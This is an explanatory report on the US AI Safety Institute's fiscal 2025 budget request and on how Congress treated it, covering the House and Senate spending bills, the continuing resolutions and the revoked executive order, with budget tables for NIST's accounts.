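# The fiscal 2025 budget request for the US AI Safety Institute and what Congress did with it

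## How Congress funds NIST, and the institute's first $10 million

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a small federal office that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance on how to measure and manage their risks. The Biden administration created it in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency of the Department of Commerce. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Congress first addressed the institute's funding in a March 2024 spending law that allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. Two days after President Biden signed that law, his administration requested an additional $47.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ran from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025.

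### An institute without a statute

NIST runs laboratories and writes technical standards; it is not a regulator. Locascio, then its director, gave examples of its work in her May 2024 testimony to Congress, *Examining NIST’s Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*: the atomic clock behind the timestamps on stock trades, the cryptography that protects card payments, and the investigations of building failures that lead to better building codes. NIST took up AI as another measurement problem, and it had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks before the institute existed.

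On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST many new duties. That week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the institute at the president's direction, mainly to evaluate the most advanced models. The institute would also help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give outside researchers environments for studying emerging risks.

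Congress did not vote on any of this. In July 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), 50 groups signed a letter asking the Senate Commerce Committee to establish the institute in law. That November, the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) objected that the institute still had no formal authorization.

Congress authorizes programs and funds them in separate kinds of bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process*. An authorization bill establishes or changes an agency or program. An appropriations bill provides the money, by giving the agency legal authority to make commitments that the Treasury must pay. Congress can easily authorize a program without funding it. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, it authorized generous funding targets for NIST, but later budgets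 fell short of them.

The institute was in the opposite position, with some access to money but no authorizing law, which is irregular but legal. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2020) quotes the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, as saying that when an appropriation lacks a prior authorization, "the enacted appropriation, in effect, carries its own authorization." NIST's legal basis was even simpler, because Congress gives it a lump sum for its "necessary expenses" and the agency can use that money to run the institute. The arrangement is politically weak because an office created by executive decision has no statute protecting its name, duties or budget.

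### From the president's request to a signed law

Each year, NIST works out its budget plans first with the Commerce Department and then with the White House budget office. This planning starts so early that work on FY2026 had begun by June 2024, before Congress had settled the FY2025 budget, as the acting head of NIST's program coordination office noted in a slide presentation, *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024). After these reviews, the president sends Congress a nonbinding budget request.

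Each chamber's Appropriations Committee divides its work among subcommittees, and the one for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS) handles NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) lists the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA and the National Science Foundation among the others funded by the CJS bill. Regular CJS funding for FY2024 came to $83.5 billion, and NIST's share was under 2 percent, so the institute was a very small item in the bill.

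The subcommittee drafts the bill. The full committee amends it and sends it to the floor with a report explaining how the members want agencies to use the money. The report matters to the institute because the bill mostly sets large sums for whole accounts, while the report gives the detail about particular programs. Committee members can amend the draft report before it goes to the floor. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), nobody can amend it directly on the floor, though a change to the bill can sometimes override it.

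After the floor votes, negotiators from the two chambers agree on a single text, often a package of several bills. They also publish a joint explanatory statement, which does for the final law what the committee report did for the bill. The bill becomes law when the president signs it, which sets the enacted level for each account. If the regular bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running mostly at the previous year's level and normally comes with no report language.

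Committee reports and explanatory statements do not bind an agency the way a law does (Aherne 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*). Agencies usually follow them anyway, since the same committees will write next year's bill. The one exception is when the law itself says that an agency must follow some part of the statement, which gives that part legal force.

### How the wording of a spending law works

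NIST has three main accounts. The research account, formally Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), pays for the laboratories and all of the AI work. The other two fund construction and manufacturer support. The U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024), which set FY2024 funding, shows how much depends on a few words in the text for each account.

In the manufacturing account, $175 million "shall be for" a network of centers that advise small manufacturers, so NIST must spend that money on the centers. In the research account, "not to exceed" $9 million may go to a fund for shared overheads, so NIST could move any amount from zero to $9 million. "Up to" also sets a maximum without guaranteeing a minimum.

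The research account also holds earmarks, which is money that members of Congress direct to named outside projects rather than to NIST's own research. For FY2024 the earmarks came to $222.8 million. Congress wrote that total into the law, required NIST to pay the amounts in the explanatory statement's project table, and added that the money "may not be transferred for any other purpose."

NIST can distribute whatever remains, within limits. Moving money between programs within an account is called reprogramming. Under section 505 of the act, NIST must notify both Appropriations Committees 15 days ahead if a shift "creates or initiates a new program, project, or activity," or if it adds more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less, to an existing one. The section requires notice and does not mention approval, although an agency that ignored a committee's objection would put its next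 budget at risk.

### The $10 million

The campaign for the institute's first funding began in January 2024, three months into a fiscal year for which Congress had still not passed a CJS bill. Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell wrote to the leaders of the Senate's CJS subcommittee, asking them to include $10 million "for the establishment of" the institute (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). The senators understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in capability evaluation and red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), help form a joint research center on evaluation methods, and support a consortium through which companies and other outsiders would take part.

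Congress passed a package of six spending bills in early March 2024, and President Biden signed it on March 9. The package included the $10 million the senators had requested. They had welcomed the money as "initial funding" on March 7 in a press release, *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024).

The permission to spend $10 million on the institute came from the explanatory statement accompanying the act, printed in the Congressional Record as *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024). The amount was a ceiling, since the statement's wording is "up to." A coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, describes the arrangement accurately: NIST "may use up to $10 million" to establish and operate the institute. The act's own paragraph on the research account mentions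 the overhead fund, the earmarks, a $5,000 limit on official receptions and local transport for summer students, but not the institute. The earmarks therefore had a fixed sum with legal force, which the institute did not.

Nor did Congress add $10 million to the account to cover it. Szakal's figures, in millions of dollars, show what happened to NIST's budget that year:

| | FY2023 | FY2024 | Change |
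|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | −33.3 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 62.5 | 222.8 | +160.3 |
| NIST's own buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | −42.2 |
| Earmarks in the construction account | 332.3 | 80.2 | −252.1 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| NIST total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −167.3 |

The total for the research account rose from $953 million to $1,080 million, but the increase was entirely due to earmarks. The money for NIST's own research fell by almost 4 percent, to $857.2 million. The institute's $10 million had to come out of that sum and did not increase it. If NIST used the full amount, the rest of its research would have $847.2 million, which is $43.3 million less than the year before.

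NIST described it in the same terms. One line of Szakal's slides reads, "Reprogram up to $10M of the $857M for U.S. AI Safety Institute." The same presentation lists about 16 areas, from quantum science and cybersecurity to forensics and graphene, that NIST would hold at FY2023 levels in line with the law and the explanatory statement. With so much of the budget committed, both the overall cut and the institute's money had to come from the rest.

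The permission probably helped NIST. The agency could have tried to start the institute by reprogramming funds on its own initiative, but it would have been creating a new program in a year of cuts with only an executive order to support it. The statement let it point to the agreement of both parties' appropriators. The senators had wanted more. FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reported that lawmakers had pressed for $10 million on top of NIST's existing funds but did not get it.

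### What NIST gave up that year

The wider cut followed from the 2023 deal on the federal debt limit, which capped nondefense spending for FY2024 and FY2025. A Democratic staff member of the House science committee told FedScoop that Congress had never before cut funding for NIST's own research, and warned that other research could lose money to make room for the institute. A Republican Senate aide replied that the account had received a large increase in FY2023 and was still above its FY2022 level. Laboratories that had planned around the larger budget still had less to work with.

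Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the cut to NIST's funding a "devastating" 10 percent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024). That matches the fall in NIST's total, but most of the fall was in construction earmarks for other institutions. Without earmarks, funding for NIST's own research, buildings and manufacturing programs fell about 6 percent, from $1,232.5 million to $1,157 million.

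Even so, the effects were quick. Locascio told the House science committee in May 2024 that NIST had been forced to "stop hiring and filling gaps," as FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024) reported. The agency paused work on new standards for electric vehicles and on new capacity for clinical and biological standards. It kept its permanent staff, but Axios reported that it let go students and postdoctoral researchers working in those fields. The institute can explain only a small part of this, because even the full $10 million would have been less than a quarter of the $43.3 million lost to the rest of NIST's research. The cut itself accounted for the remainder.

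At the same hearing, the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised the AI work but worried that new responsibilities "may end up taking focus away from core NIST programs" (Taylor 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). His concern had some basis, because as long as the institute was funded from the research account, any money it gained was unavailable to NIST's other laboratories.

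By then NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, well below the ceiling. Money in the research account does not expire at the end of the year, so the agency could carry forward whatever it didn't spend. Two Democrats on the committee, Suzanne Bonamici and Gabe Amo, asked how far NIST would have to scale back its plans for the institute if funding stayed low. Locascio answered that NIST was on track to meet the deadlines in the executive order, but that developing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research would be "very, very tough" without more money.

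## The March 2024 request for $47.7 million more

In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, NIST asked to increase a single AI line in its laboratory budget from $35.0 million and 28 positions to $82.7 million and 72 positions. The AI Safety Institute was one of two things the increase would pay for. The Biden administration never sent Congress a separate budget for the institute.

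NIST also requested an increase of $178.3 million, nearly four times as large, to modernize one radiation physics building. Within the research account, though, most of the new program money was for AI, and the other $13.9 million was for quantum technology.

### One line, two parts

NIST tied the $47.7 million to the duties Biden's executive order had given it. Under the first part, the institute would produce guidelines, tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for finding and reducing dangerous capabilities in AI models. It would also run its own evaluations and sponsor competitions and joint research on red teaming and on watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so people can identify it later.

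The second part covered NIST's wider AI work. The agency would research better ways to evaluate AI systems, begin building infrastructure to test them, write guidance on transparency, and help organizations apply its voluntary risk framework.

NIST did not divide the $47.7 million between the two parts, and readers cannot work out the split from the descriptions because both parts include research on how to evaluate AI systems. This left NIST room to adjust as the institute took shape, but it also meant that Congress could grant the whole increase without deciding how much the institute would get. A committee could also praise NIST's AI research and leave the institute out.

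### What the increase would buy

NIST did break the sum down by type of spending:

| Type of spending | $ million |
|---|---|
| Grants | 14.00 |
| Research and development contracts | 13.45 |
| Pay and benefits | 5.69 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 5.09 |
| Other services from outside government | 3.76 |
| Equipment | 2.78 |
| Goods and services from other federal agencies | 1.08 |
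| Supplies and materials | 0.94 |
| Equipment operation and maintenance | 0.57 |
| Travel, transport and printing | 0.34 |
| Total | 47.70 |

Grants and research contracts account for 58 percent of the total, and pay and benefits for only 12 percent, so NIST was planning to pay other organizations for much of the work and have a fairly small staff direct it. The categories are standard accounting classes and show little about what the money was for. For instance, they do not show how much NIST meant to spend on the computing power it would need to test large models.

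The 44 new posts were for 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, 4 program managers and 4 support staff. The number of social scientists fits NIST's view of AI risk, which included bias and effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities. Salaries ranged from about $75,000 for support staff to about $164,000 for the most senior specialists. NIST assumed that hiring would take time and budgeted for only three-quarters of a year's pay, so keeping the same 44 people would have cost about $1.4 million more in salaries the following year.

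### Three benchmarks in the first year

NIST gave Congress one performance measure for this work, which was the number of benchmarks it would evaluate on newly developed AI testbeds (controlled setups for running tests).

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Congress could have used these numbers to check whether NIST had built the testbeds and was using them at the pace it had promised, but for very little else. The count does not cover how many AI models NIST tested, how good the benchmarks were, or whether any developer fixed a problem as a result. A trivial benchmark would count the same as one that measures whether a model can help someone build weapons.

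The row of zeros is close to true by definition, since NIST could hardly use new testbeds that it had no money to build. It does not mean that the existing $35.0 million bought nothing. Most of the first year's $47.7 million was plainly for things other than the three benchmarks, such as guidelines and research, for which NIST set no target. Otherwise, each benchmark would have cost about $16 million.

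The measure also fits the institute poorly, because NIST listed testing infrastructure under its wider AI work. The one number NIST gave Congress may therefore not have been about the institute.

### A comparison with a budget that no longer existed

NIST prepared its submission under a continuing resolution and compared the request with a full year of funding at that temporary level. For the research account, that level was $953 million, the same as in FY2023. The final FY2024 law came two days before the request, too late for NIST to redo its tables. One table lists $462.3 million as the "enacted" FY2024 figure for construction, but the actual figure was $168.0 million.

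NIST's total request of $1,498.5 million was a cut or an increase depending on the baseline. It was $128.8 million below the temporary baseline, but NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary, published that July, shows it as $38.5 million above the enacted level. Some supporters relied on the earlier comparison. A letter posted by ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, urged Congress to approve the full request because it was "already a decrease."

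The relevant comparison for the AI money is the budget for NIST's own research, excluding earmarks. The final FY2024 law had provided $857.2 million, and NIST was asking for $975.0 million, an increase of $117.8 million. AI and quantum technology together made up $61.6 million of that increase. The remaining $56.2 million would have reversed the FY2024 cut and covered rising costs. If Congress had only added $47.7 million to the enacted level and told NIST to spend it on AI, the cut would have remained in place for the other laboratories.

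NIST proposed to pay for the increase by ending earmarks. In the research account, its tables show $62.5 million in savings from earmarks and $61.6 million in new program spending. The plan required members of Congress to give up projects they had picked themselves.

### $30 million, $50 million or $65 million

Several other figures went around that spring, and people sometimes took them for the institute's budget.

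The White House's *Department of Commerce*, a chapter of the president's budget, gave the largest figure, $65 million for AI across the whole department. It is easy to mistake this for the institute's own request because nearly all of the description is about the institute. The White House also gave the institute a more political role than NIST did, which was to produce guidance that regulators could use when "considering rulemaking and enforcement" on matters such as algorithmic discrimination.

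On May 15, Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, asked the Senate's CJS subcommittee for an additional $62.1 million for AI (*Statement of Gina M. Raimondo*, 2024). She did not explain why this total differed from $65 million. The request included $8.9 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, to collect reports from AI developers and cloud companies. It also included an unstated amount for a policy lab at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Subtracting the bureau's $8.9 million and NIST's $47.7 million leaves about $5.5 million for the lab and anything else.

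Within a day of the budget's release, the Center for AI Policy welcomed "the proposed $50 million for the US AI Safety Institute" in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). But in her written testimony in May, Locascio applied the $50 million to the goals of the executive order and the institute together. That figure is $2.3 million higher than the increase in NIST's submission, and she did not explain the difference. Rounding seems unlikely, since she wrote "$50.0 million" and gave other items to the nearest $100,000.

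Only one of the figures was for the institute alone. Raimondo told the House CJS subcommittee on May 8 that "we are asking for $30 million for the AI Safety Institute at NIST," according to the transcript in the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2025*. If she was right, the institute would have received three times its FY2024 ceiling of $10 million, and about $17.7 million of the increase would have gone to NIST's other AI work. This is the best available estimate of the split, but it rests on one sentence in an opening statement. In her written testimony to the Senate a week later, Raimondo promised the institute "increased funding" and named no amount.

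### The case for the money

Locascio made an economic argument to the House science committee. She wrote that people don't adopt technologies they don't trust, and that a country that is slow to adopt a technology loses its chance to lead in it. NIST's tests and standards would build that trust. Her argument presented safety work as helping the AI industry, which was probably the best way to present it to a Republican House.

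Market failure was another argument for public funding. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a later memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that no single company has the incentive or the standing to develop common tests and standards. If NIST developed them, all companies could use them, including new ones that could not afford to build their own. This seems to be the strongest argument for public funding in particular, although it supports NIST's AI work as a whole and not any given sum for the institute.

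In *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared the institute with its British counterpart. They noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute had started with £100 million (about $126 million) and had already hired several leading researchers. The £100 million was more than ten times what the US institute had. Even the full $47.7 million would have been well under half of it, although an initial endowment and a yearly increase are not quite comparable.

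The broadest support came in a letter of April 23, 2024 to the leaders of both chambers' Appropriations Committees and CJS subcommittees. Five groups organized it: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the software trade association BSA, the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and Public Knowledge. They counted more than 80 signatories in their press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy carried in *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024). Gastfriend (2024), writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted more than 90. The Senate copy, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), has just under 90 names.

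The signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Free Software Foundation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Google, Meta and Anthropic are not on the Senate copy. Groups this different could agree because they were asking for measurement and voluntary standards, which would not bind any company. The letter is good evidence that few in the AI world opposed NIST. It is weaker evidence of support for the institute itself, since the signatories asked for the $47.7 million as a whole and, like NIST, did not break it down.

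Locascio also told the committee that leaking roofs had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and that an outside review had found about 63 percent of NIST's research facilities below the federal standard. The buildings have their own account, but the same subcommittees fund both, so a member who accepted everything she said about AI could still have decided to put repairs first.

### What members asked

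Raimondo's appearance before the House CJS subcommittee on May 8 was the administration's main chance to win over the members who would draft the House bill. Two members, both Democrats, asked about the department's AI programs.

Matt Cartwright of Pennsylvania, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Raimondo what AI investments she was proposing. She replied that the institute would develop standards, such as what counts as adequate watermarking or red teaming. Cartwright then checked that the institute would be part of NIST, which suggests that it was still new to the people deciding its budget. He had also asked whether the department could hire enough technical experts. Raimondo said that she worried about it "constantly," but that the department had just recruited a leading scientist from OpenAI.

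Joseph Morelle of New York, who had written a bill against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, asked how NIST would help people tell real content from fake. Raimondo said that NIST would work on detection and on standards for watermarks, but that Congress would have to pass a law if it wanted companies to label AI-generated content. Morelle added that the data used to train AI models deserved more attention.

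No one at the hearing expressed doubts about the institute, but the Republicans, who held the majority, hardly discussed it, so the lack of criticism doesn't show that they approved. They did object to other parts of the request. Andrew Clyde of Georgia said he could not support more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security after it had restricted gun exports. Jake Ellzey of Texas brought up the $34 trillion national debt and asked Raimondo to justify a new office for supply chains, warning that a bureaucracy is hard to shrink once it has grown. His reasoning would have applied equally well to the institute. Republicans' questions about NIST concerned a backlog in certifying encryption products and a proposal on patent rights. Nobody from either party asked how NIST would divide the $47.7 million or what Congress would get for it.

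Two weeks later, on May 22, Locascio went before the House science committee, which oversees NIST but does not write its spending bill. Frank Lucas, the committee's chair, cautioned that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right," according to OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas cautions against rushing AI research* (2024). By then, Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee had already proposed a 6 percent cut, and Zoe Lofgren asked whether the cut would reduce NIST's staff. Locascio answered, "Yes, we will have to consider that," FedScoop reported.

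## The House and Senate bills of summer 2024

House Republicans released their CJS bill, H.R. 9026, on June 25, 2024, and the subcommittee took it up the next morning, according to Axios. The full Appropriations Committee approved it on July 9 and reported it to the House on July 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its own bill, S. 4795, on July 25. Neither bill became law, but they are the clearest record of how each chamber's appropriators responded to the $47.7 million request.

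Senate appropriators mentioned the AI Safety Institute and would have let NIST spend up to the requested amount on AI. House appropriators praised NIST's AI research but gave no figure for it and did not mention the institute in their instructions to the agency. They would also have left NIST about $100 million less for its own research than the year before.

### How an increase hid a cut

H.R. 9026 proposed $1.415 billion for NIST, $45 million below FY2024 and $83.5 million below the request. In its committee report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024), the House Appropriations Committee's majority presented the research account as an exception to the cuts. The account would get $1.003 billion, $28 million more than the president had requested.

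That comparison is accurate but misleading, because the House figure included earmarks and the president's request did not. The House Appropriations Committee's bill, *H.R. 9026* (2024), reserves $245.7 million of the account for outside projects and, like the FY2024 law, bars NIST from using that money for other purposes. The earmarks would leave NIST $757.3 million for its own research, compared with $857.2 million in FY2024 and $975.0 million in the request.

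The laboratories would therefore have lost $99.9 million in a year. The FY2024 cut, which had already led NIST to stop hiring, was a third as large.

Outside analysts also excluded earmarks. The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* put the cut to the research account at 11.7 percent without earmarks, which matches the figures above. The American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2025 National Institute of Standards and Technology*, leaves earmarks out of its NIST charts by default because Congress has added so many in recent years.

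The bill as a whole included about $1 billion in earmarks for 895 projects that 315 members had requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024). About a quarter of that money would have gone through NIST's research account, where earmarks would have grown by $22.9 million.

House appropriators, however, shifted most of the money cut from the laboratories to buildings. Their bill would have raised the construction account by $32 million to $200 million. Almost half of the FY2024 construction money had gone to earmarks, but the House bill set none aside for them, so funding for NIST's own buildings would have more than doubled, from $87.8 million to $200 million.

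That gain of $112.2 million is slightly more than the laboratories' loss. Excluding earmarks, NIST's total budget would have risen from $1,157.0 million to $1,169.3 million. Locascio had told Congress about leaking roofs and ruined microscopes, and the House bill would have helped fix them, though it provided $111.5 million less for construction than requested. But NIST pays for AI work from the research account, so the institute would have been competing for less money.

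### What House appropriators wrote about AI

The committee's report includes several short paragraphs on AI. The main one supports AI research and measurement "within NIST's core mission objectives" and cites three provisions in two laws, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and the defense authorization act for FY2021. Congress passed both laws before the institute existed. NIST wrote its voluntary risk framework under one of these provisions, so the paragraph fits the agency's wider AI work well, but it fits the institute only if NIST treats the institute as a way to carry out those older duties.

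Two other passages relate more closely to the institute's own work. In one, the committee encouraged NIST to continue building "evaluation, auditing, and red-teaming capabilities" that help with cybersecurity and biosecurity. In the other, it encouraged NIST to make sure its tools for preventing the misuse of AI in making DNA and other genetic material also guard against pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The committee also encouraged research on detecting AI-generated audio.

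None of these paragraphs includes a dollar amount. The committee did set amounts for other NIST work, including $22 million for forensic science, $8 million to train first responders to use drones and at least $3 million for research on communications during wildfires. It only encouraged the AI work, so NIST would have decided whether to spend more on it, and how much.

The committee also recommended "up to the request" for research in "critical and emerging technologies," without saying which technologies it meant. If the phrase covered AI, the committee was allowing NIST to spend the full amount it had asked for.

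The general passage probably covered AI. Elsewhere in the report, the committee used the same phrase for a February 2024 list from the White House's National Science and Technology Council, and that list includes AI. In addition, all of the new program money in NIST's request for the research account was for AI or quantum technology. The committee gave quantum its own paragraph, so without AI there would have been little new money for the general passage to refer to.

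AI also has its own paragraph, but the committee left out the words "up to the request" there after using them for quantum technology and cybersecurity. The committee may have wanted to spend less on AI, or different staff members may just have drafted the paragraphs. In either case, NIST could have cited the general passage to defend an increase. But the passage would not have supplied the money, and the account was shrinking.

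### The Senate bill

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved S. 4795 by 26 votes to 3, according to a committee press release redistributed by Public (2024). The committee's *S. 4795* (2024) would provide $1,064.2 million for the research account, including $99.1 million in earmarks. That leaves $965.2 million for NIST's own research, 12.6 percent more than in FY2024 and only about $10 million less than the request.

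The accompanying report, number 118-198, names the institute. According to the Computing Research Association, the committee allowed NIST to spend up to the amount it had requested to "advance AI research, standards, testing, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute." The committee praised NIST for creating the institute and for seeking public comment on its AI work, and directed the agency to keep seeking comment.

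Supporters took this as approval of the institute's whole budget. Gastfriend (2024) wrote in a statement that day, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Inclusion of AI Funding in Senate Appropriations*, that NIST could use up to $47.7 million to expand and operate the institute. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the bill "fully funds" the request for the institute.

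Both descriptions go beyond the wording. The ceiling covered AI research, standards and testing as well as the institute, and the committee did not divide it among them. NIST could perhaps have spent the whole increase on the institute without breaking the instructions, but it had never proposed to, and Raimondo had told the House that the institute's share was $30 million. "Fully funds" also suggests a guaranteed sum, but NIST could have spent much less than the ceiling. The committee did set a minimum for quantum research, "not less than" its FY2024 level.

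The Senate's ceiling was still worth more than the one Congress had set in March, because the Senate bill would also have increased funding for NIST's own research by about $108 million. In FY2024, the institute's $10 million had to come out of a shrinking budget. Under the Senate bill, NIST could have spent all of the additional $47.7 million on AI and had about $60 million of the increase left for its other laboratories.

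### The bills side by side

The table gives the figures in millions of dollars, with some small differences due to rounding.

| | FY2024 law | Request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research account, with earmarks | 1,080.0 | 975.0 | 1,003.0 | 1,064.2 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 222.8 | 0 | 245.7 | 99.1 |
| NIST's own research | 857.2 | 975.0 | 757.3 | 965.2 |
| Change in own research from FY2024 | | +13.7% | −11.7% | +12.6% |
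| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 311.5 | 200.0 | 110.0 |
| Earmarks in the construction account | 80.2 | 0 | 0 | 135.6 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 225.0 |
| NIST total, with earmarks | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,415.0 | 1,534.8 |
| NIST total, without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,169.3 | 1,300.2 |

Excluding earmarks, the Senate bill would have given the laboratories a large increase, and the House bill would have given them a large cut. The research account's totals don't show this because they include earmarks. The Senate total was slightly below FY2024, and the House total was above the request.

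The two committees set aside similar amounts for earmarks, $245.7 million in the House and $234.7 million in the Senate. House appropriators put all of theirs in the research account, while senators put more than half of theirs in construction. The laboratories got about $208 million more in the Senate bill, mainly because the Senate gave NIST $120 million more in total and the House gave NIST's own buildings $90 million more than the Senate did. The placement of earmarks cannot alone explain the gap, because moving them between accounts does not give NIST more money.

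### Why the House text left the institute out

House Republicans gave general reasons for cutting agency budgets but did not explain their treatment of AI in the same way. The House Appropriations Committee wrote that many agencies with important missions would lose money because Congress had to "reverse the unsustainable growth of the Federal Government." It made exceptions for a few national interests, including fighting fentanyl, national security and staying ahead of China in research and technology.

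Critics of the cuts also appealed to competition. A month before the bill came out, Lofgren (2024), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Hearing on NIST's Priorities for 2025*, called NIST a "small but mighty agency" with a critical role in supporting American industry. House appropriators gave her argument some support in their committee report, writing that NIST's work on emerging technologies would grow in importance as China stepped up its efforts, yet they proposed less money for the laboratories that do this work.

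Spending caps are one possible explanation for the House text, though senators worked under the same overall cap. The 2023 debt-limit deal still restricted nondefense spending, and McKenzie and Ambrose (2024) reported in *House Appropriators Complete FY25 Science Bills* that only a few science agencies would see increases as a result. The Senate's allocation for the CJS bill was 11.6 percent smaller than the House's, according to *FY 2025 House CJS LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2024) by COSSA, an association of social science groups.

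Those allocations are hard to compare because they are net of accounting adjustments, which can be large. The Congressional Research Service counted new appropriations before most of these adjustments and found $81.9 billion in the House bill and $86.2 billion in the Senate bill. The Senate total includes $4.5 billion that senators labeled emergency spending, which does not count against the caps. Without it, the Senate bill comes to $81.7 billion, slightly less than the House bill.

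Senators applied the emergency label to $95 million of NIST's construction money, which accounts for most of the difference between the House and Senate totals for NIST. The label let them pay for buildings outside the spending caps and use regular money for the laboratories. House appropriators did not use it this way, so any money they gave to buildings left less for research.

The caps explain much of why the House total for NIST was lower, but they did not force the cut to research. House appropriators provided $303.6 million more for NASA and $198.6 million more for the National Science Foundation, and they more than doubled the money for NIST's buildings. The caps also do not explain why the appropriators did not name the institute, because permission to spend "up to" some amount from existing funds would have added nothing to the bill's cost, as the FY2024 explanatory statement had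 shown.

Another explanation is that House Republicans were rejecting an institute that Congress had never authorized. The timing gives this some support, since appropriators from both chambers had named the institute in March and the House committee left it out of its NIST instructions four months later. The phrase "core mission objectives" also recalls Frank Lucas's worry in May that new duties would distract NIST from its core programs. In addition, the committee tied its support for AI to specific laws, none of which had created the institute.

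But the committee does not seem to have wanted to close the institute. When it wanted to stop something at NIST, it said so openly. It listed programs it would not support, including greenhouse gas measurement and a diversity initiative, and the institute was not among them. It also told NIST not to spend any money on finishing its disputed proposal on patent rights, but it encouraged red teaming and model evaluation.

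Some House Republicans were also willing to give this kind of work a basis in law. In September 2024 the House science committee took up the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have established a center for such work at NIST. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* includes safety among the concerns that the day's bills addressed. The science committee does not write spending bills, so this is only indirect evidence about the appropriators, but it suggests that Republicans could doubt the institute's legal status without having doubts about testing AI models.

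The text best supports the reading that the committee left the decision to NIST. The bill kept the usual lump sum for the agency's "necessary expenses," which was enough to run the institute. Because the committee did not mention the institute, NIST would have lost the explicit support it had in FY2024, but it would also have had no $10 million ceiling. It is less clear whether the committee intended this. Members may have disagreed about the institute or, as the questions at the May hearing would suggest, not thought about it much.

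NIST would still have had to notify both Appropriations Committees before shifting large sums. House appropriators reminded agencies that the flexibility to shift funds depended on goodwill, and that they could replace it with fixed legal limits if an agency abused it. Having just lost a tenth of its research money, NIST would have had reason to be careful about expanding a new office.

NIST's other research would also have faced a large cut if the agency had used its discretion to spend the full $82.7 million it wanted for its AI line. That would have left $674.6 million for the rest of its research. If the AI line was about $35 million in FY2024, as NIST's submission suggests, that is $147.6 million, or 18 percent, less than the same laboratories had that year.

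## The continuing resolutions and the money that followed

Neither the House nor the Senate voted on its CJS bill. When FY2025 began on October 1, 2024, the House had passed five of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate had not taken up any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025). Congress instead kept agencies running with continuing resolutions. The first became law on September 26 and lasted until December 20, and the second became law on December 21 and lasted until March 14, 2025. Such resolutions usually restrict what agencies can commit, so that Congress can still settle on a different budget for the full year. NIST therefore went almost half the year without knowing its full-year budget.

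Congress also failed to pass a law formally establishing the AI Safety Institute. Senators Cantwell and Young, who had helped win the first $10 million, sponsored a bill to do so (S. 4178), and the House science committee had its own version (H.R. 9497). Neither bill passed its chamber, and both expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

President Trump took office on January 20 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. The institute survived, but the $47.7 million request no longer had White House support. NIST had justified the request by citing the duties in the revoked order.

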